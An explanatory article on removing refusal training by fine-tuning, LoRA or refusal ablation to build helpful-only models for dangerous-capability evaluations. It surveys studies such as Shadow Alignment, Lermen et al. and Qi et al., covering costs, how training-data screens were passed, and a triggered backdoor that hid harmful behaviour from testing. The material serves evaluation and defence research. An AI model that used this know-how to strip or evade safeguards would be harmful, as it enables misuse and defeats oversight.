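# Fine-tuning away safety training to obtain helpful-only models for capability evaluation

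## Why refusals get in the way of capability tests

A dangerous-capability test measures whether an AI model could help someone do serious harm, for example by making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Developers run these tests on large language models before release, and some outside organizations run them too. Most commercial chat models have gone through refusal training, which teaches a model to decline requests its developer judges harmful, and many of the questions in a dangerous-capability test are such requests. A low score may therefore mean either that the model cannot do the task or only that it declined.

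Evaluators usually get around refusals by testing a helpful-only model, a version that complies with requests whether or not they are harmful. Some developers make such versions themselves. Where none exists, an evaluator can often make one by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on a comparatively small dataset. Attackers can do the same to an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and alter), and much of what evaluators know about the technique comes from researchers who set out to demonstrate the attack.

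### How a chat model comes to refuse

Developers build a chat model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a very large body of text. Most of its knowledge of subjects like chemistry and programming comes from this stage. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Instruction tuning then trains it on requests paired with good answers, so that it behaves like an assistant. Refusal training adds examples of declining requests, or rewards the model for declining them. Developers often run these last two stages together, so outsiders can't easily tell what each contributes.

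An early experiment changed how often a model refused, with little effect on its ordinary ability. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) trained Meta's base model LLaMA 7B on 20,000 general-purpose instructions with no safety examples. They read 50 of its responses to malicious instructions and judged 44 unsafe. They then repeated the training with 100 to 2,000 safety examples mixed in, most of them refusals, and found that 500 to 1,000 were enough to make the responses substantially less harmful. The model's score on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, was 77.16% with no safety examples and 77.09% with 2,000. However, with 2,000 safety examples, the model also refused more than half of a set of harmless questions that merely sounded dangerous, such as where one can shoot a photo.

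These models were small by present standards, and the ability benchmarks contained nothing hazardous, so the experiment does not directly show that dangerous knowledge survives refusal training. It does make that likely, because a few hundred examples changed what the model would answer without changing its measured ability.

Refusals of this sort are a safeguard in the model itself, stored in its parameters and present in any copy of them. Companies that serve a model over the internet also put safeguards around it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two separate classifiers, smaller models that sort text, one screening the user's input and the other screening the answer as the model produces it. The later *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) evaluates each output in the context of the conversation and adds probes that read the main model's internal activity. The probes make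 the distinction between the two kinds of safeguard slightly less clear, but the company can still remove them without changing the model.

Filters can also corrupt a test by changing which model answers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when a classifier flags a biology request to Claude Fable 5, the system sends it to Opus 5, a less capable model. The company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. An update that August cut these fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's testing, but requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered them, so an evaluator who ran a virology test through the public product would have been scoring Opus 5 for much of it.

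This problem is easy to fix if the developer cooperates. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, both companies relaxed some of their "model-external safeguards", a step OpenAI described as common practice in dangerous-capability evaluations. Anthropic also releases one underlying model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to its June 2026 system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's testing). Refusals that come from the model itself can't be switched off this way, so someone has to work around them or train them away.

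### A model that could score 70 and scores 14

Take a test of 100 questions and a model that could answer 70 of them correctly. Suppose it refuses 80 of the 100, picked at random. It answers the other 20, gets about 70% of those right, and ends with 14 correct answers. The evaluator who marks a refusal as a wrong answer reports 14%:

score = ability × compliance rate = 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14

Here the compliance rate is the share of requests that the model answers rather than refuses. This rate can be zero, as it was when OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss scored zero on one test because it refused.

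Counting only the answered questions gives 14 out of 20, or 70% again, but this estimate assumes that the model refuses questions at random. Even if it does, the estimate has a standard deviation of about nine percentage points, because 20 questions are a small sample. The larger problem is the assumption itself, because refusal training targets requests that look harmful, and those may well be the questions that matter most in a dangerous-capability test. If refusals aren't random, 14 right answers, 6 wrong ones and 80 refusals could come from a model able to answer only 14 of the questions or from one able to answer 94. Conversely, a model able to answer 70 could score anything from 0 to 20, depending on which questions it refused.

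The same multiplication can legitimately be used to measure the effect of safeguards. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, a 2025 project of the research nonprofit FAR.AI, defines a model's effective dangerous capability as accuracy times compliance rate, and the safety gap as the difference between that product with and without safeguards. In the example, removing every refusal while leaving ability intact would raise the product from 14 to 70, a gap of 56 points. The 14 reasonably describes what a person gets if they ask plainly and give up when refused, but it understates what the model can do.

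*FUSE* (2026), a framework for dangerous-capability tests, reports knowledge, resistance to attack and harmfulness of responses in different units, without combining them. It argues that knowledge alone overstates risk, since a model may hold hazardous facts and still refuse, and that refusals alone understate it, since a model that refuses most queries may give usable help on the few it answers. The difference in units is a weaker objection to FAR.AI's score, which multiplies two proportions. But that score, like the worked example, assumes that the questions a model refuses are no easier or harder for it than the ones it answers.

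Some refusals are disguised. METR, an organization that tests AI models for autonomous capabilities, lists several kinds in its guidelines, including wrongly claiming to lack an ability and doing part of a task, then suggesting that somebody else finish it. METR (2024) classes these, along with ethical refusals, as "spurious" failures, which have little to do with underlying ability and would disappear with a small amount of training or a bug fix. It recommends that evaluators fix a spurious failure and rerun the task, or even count the run as a success. "Real" failures, such as faulty reasoning about a technical concept, count as failures if they persist after a good-faith effort to fix them. METR called its recommendations reasoned guesses and had not confirmed by experiment that failures fall into these two groups. Later evidence has mostly supported classing plain ethical refusals as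 spurious.

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports the same ambiguity in an experiment where researchers deleted selected weights from models and then checked which abilities remained. Some of the pruned models refused almost every request related to harm, even requests to recognize a harmful prompt or explain what was wrong with it. The researchers could not tell whether the models had lost those abilities or still had them behind what they called a "refusal gate".

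### What proxy benchmarks can and cannot replace

One way around refusals is to use a proxy benchmark, a test of harmless questions whose answers need the same knowledge as a dangerous task. The best known is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, whose biology part consists of multiple-choice questions. Models refuse these less often because they read like exam questions and the answer is a single letter, which gives nobody instructions. An evaluator with access to the model's output probabilities can skip the reply and check which of the four letters the model assigns the highest probability.

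FAR.AI's toolkit shows that a question's format affects whether models refuse it. Its developers took the WMDP biology questions that an automatic filter classed as dangerous and rephrased them as open-ended requests. The safeguarded Llama models tended to refuse these, although the subject matter had not changed.

A proxy score therefore measures knowledge fairly cleanly, but little else. Picking the right option out of four is easier than producing the answer without options, and blind guessing already earns 25%. The benchmark does not test whether the model can write a protocol, find out why an experiment failed, or use tools to complete a task with dozens of steps. Those tasks are closer to what a misuser would want, and a safety-trained model is most likely to refuse them.

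### Four ways to get an answer

For open-ended and multi-step tests, then, the evaluator needs a model that answers. There are four main routes.

The easiest way to get past a refusal is to change the prompt. The evaluator can rephrase the request, show the model examples of compliant answers first, or write the opening words of the reply and let the model continue (called prefilling, which the pruning experimenters used). Anyone who can talk to the model can try some version of this. Prompting has the advantage of leaving the model unaltered, but a prompt that works on one question may fail on the next, and the remaining refusals still lower the score.

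A second possibility is to go back to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, from before refusal training, but that model may still refuse many harmful requests. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models and to their chat versions. The base models refused 48% on average, against 90% for the chat models, and both groups refused about 3% of harmless requests. The researchers counted refusals by looking for stock opening phrases, so they probably missed some.

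Contaminated pretraining data can explain at most part of why base models refuse requests. Commenters suspected it because web text collected after late 2022 contains ChatGPT's refusals, and because developers filter their pretraining data or add synthetic text to it. But LLaMA 1, whose pretraining data predates ChatGPT, also refused about half the requests, and Pythia, an older model with openly documented training data, refused 13%. The line between pretraining and safety training may blur further. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) examines putting safety measures into pretraining itself, which would leave only a very early, weak checkpoint without them. Base models also follow instructions poorly (LLaMA 1 sometimes just repeated the question), which lowers their scores for reasons unrelated to refusal.

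The third route is fine-tuning. When it is done deliberately to make a model comply, using example answers or rewards, it is called anti-refusal training. The fourth route, refusal ablation, requires no training. The evaluator finds one direction in the model's internal activity that accompanies refusals and deletes it. Kissane and colleagues found that this method removed refusals in two of their base models but did not seem to work on LLaMA 1.

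Who can take which route depends on access. The middle column below assumes an outside evaluator testing a closed model.

| Route | Developer | Outside evaluator | Anyone with the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting around the refusal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Checkpoint from before refusal training | Yes | Only if the developer shares it | Only if the developer published it |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | Through a fine-tuning API, within its rules, or by special arrangement | Yes |
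| Refusal ablation | Yes | Only with access to the model's internals | Yes |

A fine-tuning API lets customers train a company's closed model on their own data without receiving its weights. The table implies that anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do more to it than a professional evaluator can usually do to a closed one. The forum post *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* proposes that developers should, at a minimum, give outside evaluators a helpful-only version with the surrounding filters off, and treats good fine-tuning access as a bonus.

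### Examples, rewards and LoRA

Anti-refusal training uses the same two methods as the rest of a chat model's later training. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies requests and the answers the model ought to give. Write x for a request and y for its target answer, made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. Training adjusts the parameters to increase

Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

summed over all tokens and all examples. In words, it makes each token of the target answer more probable, given the request and the part of the answer that comes before. For anti-refusal training the targets are answers that comply.

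In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. A common version samples several answers to the same request and compares each score with the group's average. An evaluator who wants the model to comply with requests rewards answers that do so. The model keeps to its own words and knowledge, whereas supervised fine-tuning on mediocre answers can teach it to give mediocre answers. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* (2026) used both methods in sequence and mixed in mathematics problems to preserve general ability.

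Either method can update every parameter in the model, but for a large model this takes a great deal of memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the standard economy. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed freezing the original weights and training a small add-on to each chosen weight matrix. If W is such a matrix, with d rows and k columns, the altered matrix is

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where the rank r is small. The constant α sets the size of the change. B starts as all zeros, so the altered model is identical to the original before training.

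LoRA trains far fewer numbers than full fine-tuning because A and B are much smaller than W. W contains d × k numbers, while A and B together contain r × (d + k). If W is 8,192 by 8,192, it contains 67,108,864 numbers. At rank 8, LoRA trains 8 × (8,192 + 8,192) = 131,072 numbers, about 0.2% as many. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the file stored for each new version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Anyone who has the original model and one of these files can recreate the variant, and subtracting the add-on restores the original.

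LoRA's small add-on probably has enough capacity to learn to stop refusing. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets but fell behind once the data exceeded the add-on's capacity. In reinforcement learning, it matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1, which the company attributes to how little information a reward carries. A run with 10,000 mathematics problems and 32 attempts at each yields perhaps 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 add-on for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 has about 3 million trainable parameters. Learning to stop refusing is presumably a simpler change than getting better at mathematics.

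*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different structure, even when they perform equally well on the training task. An evaluator who wants the variant to match the original in everything except its refusals therefore has some reason to check that it does, whichever method produced it.

### What the model knows and what a misuser could get

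Evaluators use helpful-only variants to answer two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is what the model could do if it did not refuse. The ideal variant for this question is the original model without its refusals, and any damage done in removing them makes the measurement less accurate. The second is what a misuser could get from the model, which also depends on the misuser's skill, money and patience, whether they have the weights, and which filters they face. Someone facing good filters may get much less than the variant's score suggests, while a well-funded group with the weights may get more because it can train the model further for its specific task.

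METR's guidelines are mostly about the second question. METR wants evaluators to measure the capability reachable with "plausible amounts of post-training enhancement", because someone may steal, release or modify a model, and because even if no one does, it is hard to bound what clever prompting will achieve. Drawing out a model's full ability in a test is called elicitation, and removing refusals is only one part of it. Commenters under *Base LLMs Refuse Too* disagreed about how much the rest matters. One held that testing a helpful-only model falls short of a full-strength test, since the tester has to fine-tune the model toward the attacker's actual goal. Another replied that an evaluator can get past refusals with jailbreaks or example prompts, and that fine-tuning to draw out stronger abilities is a separate issue. They can both be right, since the first commenter was asking what a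 misuser could do and the second was asking how to get past refusals.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports a 2026 test of whether the model could run an online influence campaign by itself. The fully trained model refused, which alone would have shown nothing about its ability. The company also tested a helpful-only version, which remained well below the level needed for an autonomous operation. This is fairly good evidence about what the model can do alone, but weaker evidence about what a human propagandist could do by using the model for the parts it does well.

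European policy also focuses more on the second question. In July 2025, the European Commission released the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Its safety chapter calls for elicitation that matches the capabilities of potential misusers and lists fine-tuning as one possible method. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers' published reports against that standard. Anthropic reported using helpful-only variants in its tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI reported using them "where relevant" but did not specify which tests. Google DeepMind described tools, repeated attempts and prompt engineering but no helpful-only variant. The institute found no mention of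 elicitation from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

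## Llama 2-Chat, 2023: refusals removed for under 200 dollars

In October 2023, Yang, Wang and colleagues showed in *Shadow Alignment* that training on 100 harmful questions paired with compliant answers could undo a chat model's refusal training. Researchers now call this harmful fine-tuning. It took less than an hour on one GPU. The team tested it on eight open-weight chat models from five organizations, including the versions of Meta's Llama 2-Chat with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (7B and 13B).

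The researchers then asked each model 200 new questions about illegal activity, hate speech and malware, three topics they had kept out of the training data. Before the training, the two Llama models complied with none of these questions, and no model complied with more than 25.5%. Afterwards, all eight complied with at least 98%. After training on only 50 examples, the 13B model complied with 93%.

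The fine-tuning also removed most refusals in Chinese and French, although all the training examples were single questions in English. The altered 13B Llama model complied with 98.5% of the test questions in Chinese and 92.5% in French. The original model had complied with about 19% in each language, so its refusals were already weaker outside English.

*Llama 2* (2023), the paper that introduced the models, describes three kinds of safety training that Meta used: example answers to adversarial prompts, reinforcement learning with a separate reward model for safety, and a step that taught the model to answer as though a safety instruction preceded every prompt. Yang and colleagues put the safety data at about 100,000 examples, a thousand times as many as they used to undo the training. So few examples are probably enough because refusing is fairly separate from the rest of what the model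 has learned.

Hobbyists removed Llama 2's refusals before academic researchers did. Uncensored versions of the 7B model appeared in public repositories within two days of the release, according to *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023). Academic researchers then measured how completely the refusals were removed and what else changed.

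### The 70B model

Yang and colleagues had updated every parameter of their models and lacked the hardware to test anything larger than 13B. Later the same month, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) reported in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* that they had removed the 70B model's refusals on a single GPU. It was the largest Llama 2-Chat model and the most capable open-weight model available when Meta released it. They used LoRA and stored the frozen original weights at reduced precision to save memory. They did the same with the 7B and 13B models, and a 2024 revision of the paper added Mixtral, a newer open-weight model from Mistral.

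The budget of under $200 covered renting the GPU and generating the training data with other language models. The dataset was much larger than the one in *Shadow Alignment*. *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024), a follow-up from Palisade Research, where Rogers-Smith and Ladish worked, puts it at about 5,000 question-and-answer pairs. Lermen and colleagues did not publish the data or the altered models.

They measured refusals on two benchmarks. The first was AdvBench, an existing set of 520 harmful instructions. The original models refused almost all of these, while the altered 70B model refused 5, or about 1%. But AdvBench is a rather poor test. Lermen and colleagues found that 24 of its instructions were slight variations on one question about building a bomb, and that it had none about large-scale dangers such as biological weapons.

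They therefore wrote a second benchmark, RefusalBench, with 783 questions in seven categories, including hacking, misinformation and a mixed category with many weapons questions. The original 70B model refused 744 of them (95%) and the altered one refused 5 (0.6%). An eighth category contained 103 requests to reproduce copyrighted material, which the training data had not covered. Including these raised the altered model's refusal rate to 1.9%, so it must have refused about a dozen of them. It still complied with most requests on this new topic, but less consistently than on the others.

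Lermen and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases. On RefusalBench, a person also read all 886 of the altered model's answers and added any refusals the search had missed, so the low figure there is fairly reliable. The AdvBench figure comes from the phrase search alone.

Lermen and colleagues also tried a simple jailbreak, a change to the prompt meant to get around refusals. The original Llama 2-Chat models still refused 35% to 55% of AdvBench prompts with the jailbreak, while the altered 7B and 70B models refused none. An evaluator who relied on that jailbreak would have missed up to about half of the answers. Better jailbreaks existed, so this doesn't show that fine-tuning beats prompting in general.

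### Did the models keep their abilities?

To check whether the training had damaged the models, both groups used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects from elementary to professional level.

| Model | Tested by | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | Yang and colleagues | 46.6% | 47.0% |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | Yang and colleagues | 54.6% | 54.5% |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | Lermen and colleagues | 62% | 63% |
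| Mixtral | Lermen and colleagues | 68.3% | 67.6% |

Lermen and colleagues' only other ability test was HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a short passage. The 70B model's score went from 82% to 83%, and Mixtral's from 85.9% to 85.3%.

These results rule out broad damage, because a model that had lost much of its knowledge or its ability to process ordinary language would have scored worse. They are weaker evidence about the abilities that matter in a dangerous-capability test. Both benchmarks are multiple-choice, like WMDP, and could miss damage to longer written answers.

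The *Shadow Alignment* results contain a hint of this. Yang and colleagues also tested their models on grade-school mathematics problems, which require written-out reasoning. The 13B Llama model lost 2.5 percentage points there (43.1% to 40.6%) but only 0.1 on MMLU. The mathematics losses are small and could partly be noise, but at least six of the eight models got worse, by up to 3 points. The averages the researchers emphasized hide larger changes on individual benchmarks. Baichuan 2 7B gained 7.9 points on a set of reasoning tasks and lost 6.3 on a test of physical common sense, while its average over six benchmarks fell by just 0.7.

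It would be most useful to compare the two models on the harmful questions, but the original model refuses those and so provides no baseline. Yang and colleagues had two people rate the altered 13B model's harmful answers, and the raters put 76% in the worst of five categories, which shows that the model did more than agree to help. However, the raters judged how harmful the answers were, and nobody tested whether the instructions would work. Volkov likewise notes that refusal benchmarks measure whether a model attempts a reply, so a model that produces gibberish can get a perfect score.

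### From compliance to danger

Lermen and colleagues concluded that developers should evaluate the risks from fine-tuning before deciding to release a model's weights. They noted that Meta's paper described its safety training and adversarial testing in detail but did not discuss fine-tuning for misuse. They also stressed that a developer can't recall released weights if the model later turns out to be capable of serious harm.

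The case for this recommendation is strong even if Llama 2 itself is not dangerous. Gopal and colleagues estimated that renting the computing power to train Llama 2 70B would cost $3 million to $6 million. Removing its refusals cost less than 0.01% of that. Anyone able to misuse a model of this size in a sophisticated way could surely afford to remove them, so a risk assessment that tests only the refusing version covers a model that a determined misuser would not use.

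Whether the altered Llama 2 was dangerous depends on the kind of harm. Of the 783 main questions in RefusalBench, 363 concern hate, harassment or misinformation. Writing an insulting message or a false news story takes little skill, and Llama 2 could already write fluently. A model that stops refusing such requests can therefore do much of the harm straight away, although people can also write these things without help.

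Hacking and biological weapons require much more skill, and the available evidence suggests that Llama 2 didn't have it. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (Fang, Bindu et al., 2024) tested ten models' ability to hack test websites containing 15 known types of vulnerability, with five attempts at each. GPT-4 succeeded on 11 of the 15 and GPT-3.5 on one. All three sizes of Llama 2-Chat failed on all 15, as did Mixtral and the four other open models.

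Fang and colleagues tested the ordinary Llama 2-Chat models and gave no count of refusals, so some of the zeros could be refusals. But they reported that many of the open models, including the 70B Llama, failed because they could not use the tools correctly. Another open model, OpenChat 3.5, could use the tools and tried the right kind of attack about a quarter of the time, but never completed one. Inability is therefore the more likely explanation for most of the failures, though a run with a helpful-only variant would have settled the question.

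Gopal and colleagues gave 17 people the standard Llama 2 70B chat model and an uncensored version of it, and asked them to find out how someone might obtain a historical pandemic virus. The standard model almost always rejected openly malicious requests, while the uncensored one nearly always tried to answer. In one to three hours, no participant gathered enough information to succeed, although one came very close. False answers wasted a good deal of the participants' time.

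Gopal and colleagues interpreted this as a warning about more capable models. They also found that the uncensored model could supply every missing piece of information when they asked the right questions themselves. But they already knew what to ask and which answers to ignore, which weakens this evidence. Participants could also search the web, and there was no comparison group using the internet alone, so the experiment can't show how much the model added to what a search engine would have provided.

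Two studies from early 2024 included that comparison. For *The operational risks of AI in large-scale biological attacks*, a report from the research organization RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had small teams plan an attack with or without a language model and found no measurable difference in how viable the plans were. OpenAI had people work individually and concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, pointed out that even this might overstate the danger, because the experiment tested access to information rather than the ability to make a weapon. Other critics thought OpenAI's statistical correction was too strict about which results counted as significant.

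Lermen and colleagues described the risk from the models of the time as limited. Harmful fine-tuning had raised Llama 2's compliance rate to nearly 100%, but its ability on the hardest tasks was still close to zero, so the product of the two in the safety-gap calculation was also close to zero. Their assessment applied only to that generation of models. Fang and colleagues expected open models to become capable of hacking websites with further tuning.

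### Cheaper training and fewer examples

The computing cost soon fell. In July 2024, Volkov reported removing refusals from Llama 3 70B in 45 minutes on one GPU for less than $2.50, and from the 8B version in 5 minutes for less than 50 cents. The resulting add-on was under 100 megabytes. The drop from $200 to $2.50 overstates the saving, because Volkov reused existing training data and counted only GPU time, whereas the earlier figure included making the data.

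More recent work has focused on how few examples are needed. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) propose a fine-tuning method that preserves a model's refusals. For comparison, they also trained five open models on only 10 harmful examples, using ordinary LoRA with no protection. The table gives the "attack success rate" of these undefended models on three sets of harmful requests.

| Model | AdvBench | DirectHarm4 | JailbreakBench |
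|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 72% | 71% | 78% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69% | 68% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 69% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 71% | 70% | 76% |

In every row, success and refusal add up to 100%, so "success" means only that the model did not refuse. A separate harmfulness score averaged a little under 4, where 5 is the worst, but the comparison lacks matching scores for the unaltered models. In another experiment in the paper, apparently with a different training method, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 7% to 41%. The collapse is therefore real, though its size depends on the training method.

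Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even without harmful data. After Asif and Amiri trained Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary mathematics problems, it complied with 34% to 39% of the harmful requests.

The differences between the models in the table are too small to rank them. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) repeated the same fine-tuning with different random seeds, the arbitrary numbers that determine details such as the order of the training data. One small Llama model complied with 73% of harmful requests under one seed and 82% under another. Asif and Amiri give a single figure for each case, and a nine-point variation would be at least as large as most of the gaps between their models.

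All five models date from 2024 and have at most 14 billion parameters, so these baselines are not direct evidence about the largest open models of 2026. After training on 10 examples, the models still refused between a fifth and a third of the requests, whereas Lermen and colleagues reached 99% compliance with thousands of examples. This much compliance is ample for an attacker, who can ask again after a refusal, but an evaluator who used such a model as a helpful-only variant would record many refusals as failures.

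## GPT-3.5 and GPT-4: fine-tuning through a company's service

OpenAI never released the weights of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, whereas anyone could download Llama 2's. But in August 2023 OpenAI announced a fine-tuning API, and within two months researchers had used it to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals.

A customer of such a service uploads a file of example conversations. The company trains a copy of the model on its own machines and gives the customer an address to send prompts to. The company keeps the weights, so the customer can't use refusal ablation. In 2023, OpenAI let customers change only one training setting, the number of passes through the data. Current services offer somewhat more control. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes that setting and two others, the size of the trained add-on and a multiplier for the learning rate (how far each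 training step moves the parameters). Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, which covers some OpenAI models, describes how customers can write their own grader for reinforcement learning. The company still controls the rest of the procedure, including anything it adds to the customer's data.

A policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI argues that these fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. The 2023 experiments support this, at least for the models of that time.

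### Ten examples for less than 20 cents

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 7B Llama 2-Chat on 10, 50 or 100 explicitly harmful instructions paired with compliant answers. They then gave each model 330 new harmful instructions, 30 in each of 11 categories taken from OpenAI's and Meta's lists of prohibited uses. GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table gives the share of responses that received a 5.

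| Harmful training examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2-Chat 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 88.8% | 50.0% |
| 50 | 87.0% | 80.3% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 80.0% |

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10 examples cost less than $0.20 and changed the model nearly as much as fine-tuning it on 100. The small differences between the model's three runs are probably noise. The researchers used the same surrounding prompt before and after training, so the change comes from the training.

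Training on 10 examples affected GPT-3.5 much more than Llama, but the difference could come from the training procedure just as well as from weaker refusals in GPT-3.5. Qi and colleagues chose the procedure for Llama, while OpenAI chose most of it for GPT-3.5. Like the *Shadow Alignment* ratings, the scores reflect how harmful an answer looked, not whether its instructions would work.

### Harmless data weakens refusals too

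Qi and colleagues also trained both models on Alpaca and Dolly, two public datasets of ordinary instructions and answers, as a customer with no bad intentions might. One pass through Alpaca raised the share of maximally harmful responses from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Dolly had a slightly smaller effect on both. (The starting figures differ from those in the table because each dataset came with its own surrounding prompt.)

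The researchers suggest two explanations. The model may partly forget its refusal training as it learns something else, or training it to be helpful may conflict with training it to refuse. The experiment doesn't distinguish between them. More passes through the data did not reliably make the models more harmful. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, because a model that fits its training examples too closely also gets worse at answering harmful requests.

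Safety weakened more for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other categories, in both models and with every harmless dataset. Qi and colleagues thought the original safety training might have covered these topics less well, though the pretraining data could also explain the pattern.

This evidence therefore suggests that fine-tuning on harmless data is a poor way to make a helpful-only variant. After training on Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo still did not give a fully harmful answer to about two thirds of the requests. The topics on which it complied depended on where its refusals were weakest, so an evaluator comparing its scores on malware and biology would partly be comparing refusal rates.

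GPT-4 seems to have been more sensitive than GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning on harmless data. *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (2023) reports that OpenAI's filter blocked explicitly harmful training sets for GPT-4, but that harmless ones raised the model's average harmfulness score from 1.07 to 4.6 out of 5. GPT-3.5 Turbo had reached only 2.47 after fine-tuning on Alpaca. The size of the gap means little, because the two experiments used different training sets and different test questions, and the GPT-4 questions came from AdvBench, which contains many near-duplicates.

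### GPT-4 and 340 examples

In *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, resisted deliberate training to remove its protections no better than less capable models. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is one of the methods developers use for refusal training.) The team worked with OpenAI as authorized attackers, as the company had not yet opened GPT-4 fine-tuning to the public.

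They trained the model on 340 harmful prompts, with answers written by an uncensored version of Llama 2 70B. On 59 test prompts, the number of successful answers rose from 4 (6.8%) to 56 (94.9%). The four prompts that the original model answered were mild, such as a request for tax advice. An author labeled the responses without knowing which model had written each one, and counted an answer as a success even if it came with some discouragement.

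The researchers estimated that repeating the process would cost just under $245. More than half of that would go to paying people to write the prompts. The training would cost $63, assuming GPT-4 costs 30 times as much to fine-tune as GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The 59 test prompts came from the same sources as the training prompts, so the 94.9% rate is probably higher than an evaluator would see on unfamiliar questions. The researchers also wrote 16 harder prompts, and the fine-tuned model answered 10 of them when asked directly. It answered the other six, including one about modifying a gun and one about a biological weapon, only after several turns of conversation meant to make it more compliant. The original GPT-4 still refused after the same kind of conversation.

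Zhan and colleagues also compared the two versions of GPT-4 on ordinary benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Original GPT-4 | Fine-tuned GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 82.0% | 81.3% |
| AGIEval (human entrance and licensing exams) | 53.3% | 51.4% |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 37% | 35% |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 85.1% | 82.1% |

The losses are small but consistent. GPT-4's mathematics scores are strangely low for such a strong model, and GPT-3.5 Turbo got only 2% before fine-tuning, so the models probably didn't have a fair chance to write out their working. The mathematics results are therefore weak evidence that the altered GPT-4 could still reason as well as before.

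### Screening the data and testing the result

OpenAI was already screening customers' training data when Qi and colleagues ran their experiments, but its screen flagged none of their 100 harmful examples. GPT-4, acting as judge, gave all 100 the highest harmfulness score, so a better screen was possible. However, GPT-4 flagged none of a second set of 10 examples, which contained nothing explicitly harmful, and training on those raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate to 87.3%.

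After Zhan and colleagues reported their results, OpenAI began to filter some harmful prompts, but the team's training examples still passed the filter when the paper was published. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) lists defenses in use by then, including filtering the training data, testing the tuned model, and moderating its inputs and outputs after deployment. Microsoft does the first two automatically. If its filter finds harmful content above a set severity, the training job fails and the customer learns which categories of content caused the failure. If the job succeeds, Microsoft tests the new model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it.

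A company can also mix refusal examples into the customer's data. When Qi and colleagues added 100 of these to their 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of maximally harmful responses was 23.0% instead of 91.8%. With Alpaca, the rate fell at best from 31.8% to 19.7%. Both reduced rates are still well above the original model's.

None of these defenses is complete. Qi and colleagues made a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that would have looked fairly safe in a test, with 4.2% of its responses maximally harmful. When the prompt contained a trigger known only to them, the rate rose to 63.3%. In 2025, FAR.AI reported in *Jailbreak-Tuning* that it had fine-tuned models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to comply fully with seriously harmful requests.

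### What an evaluator can learn this way

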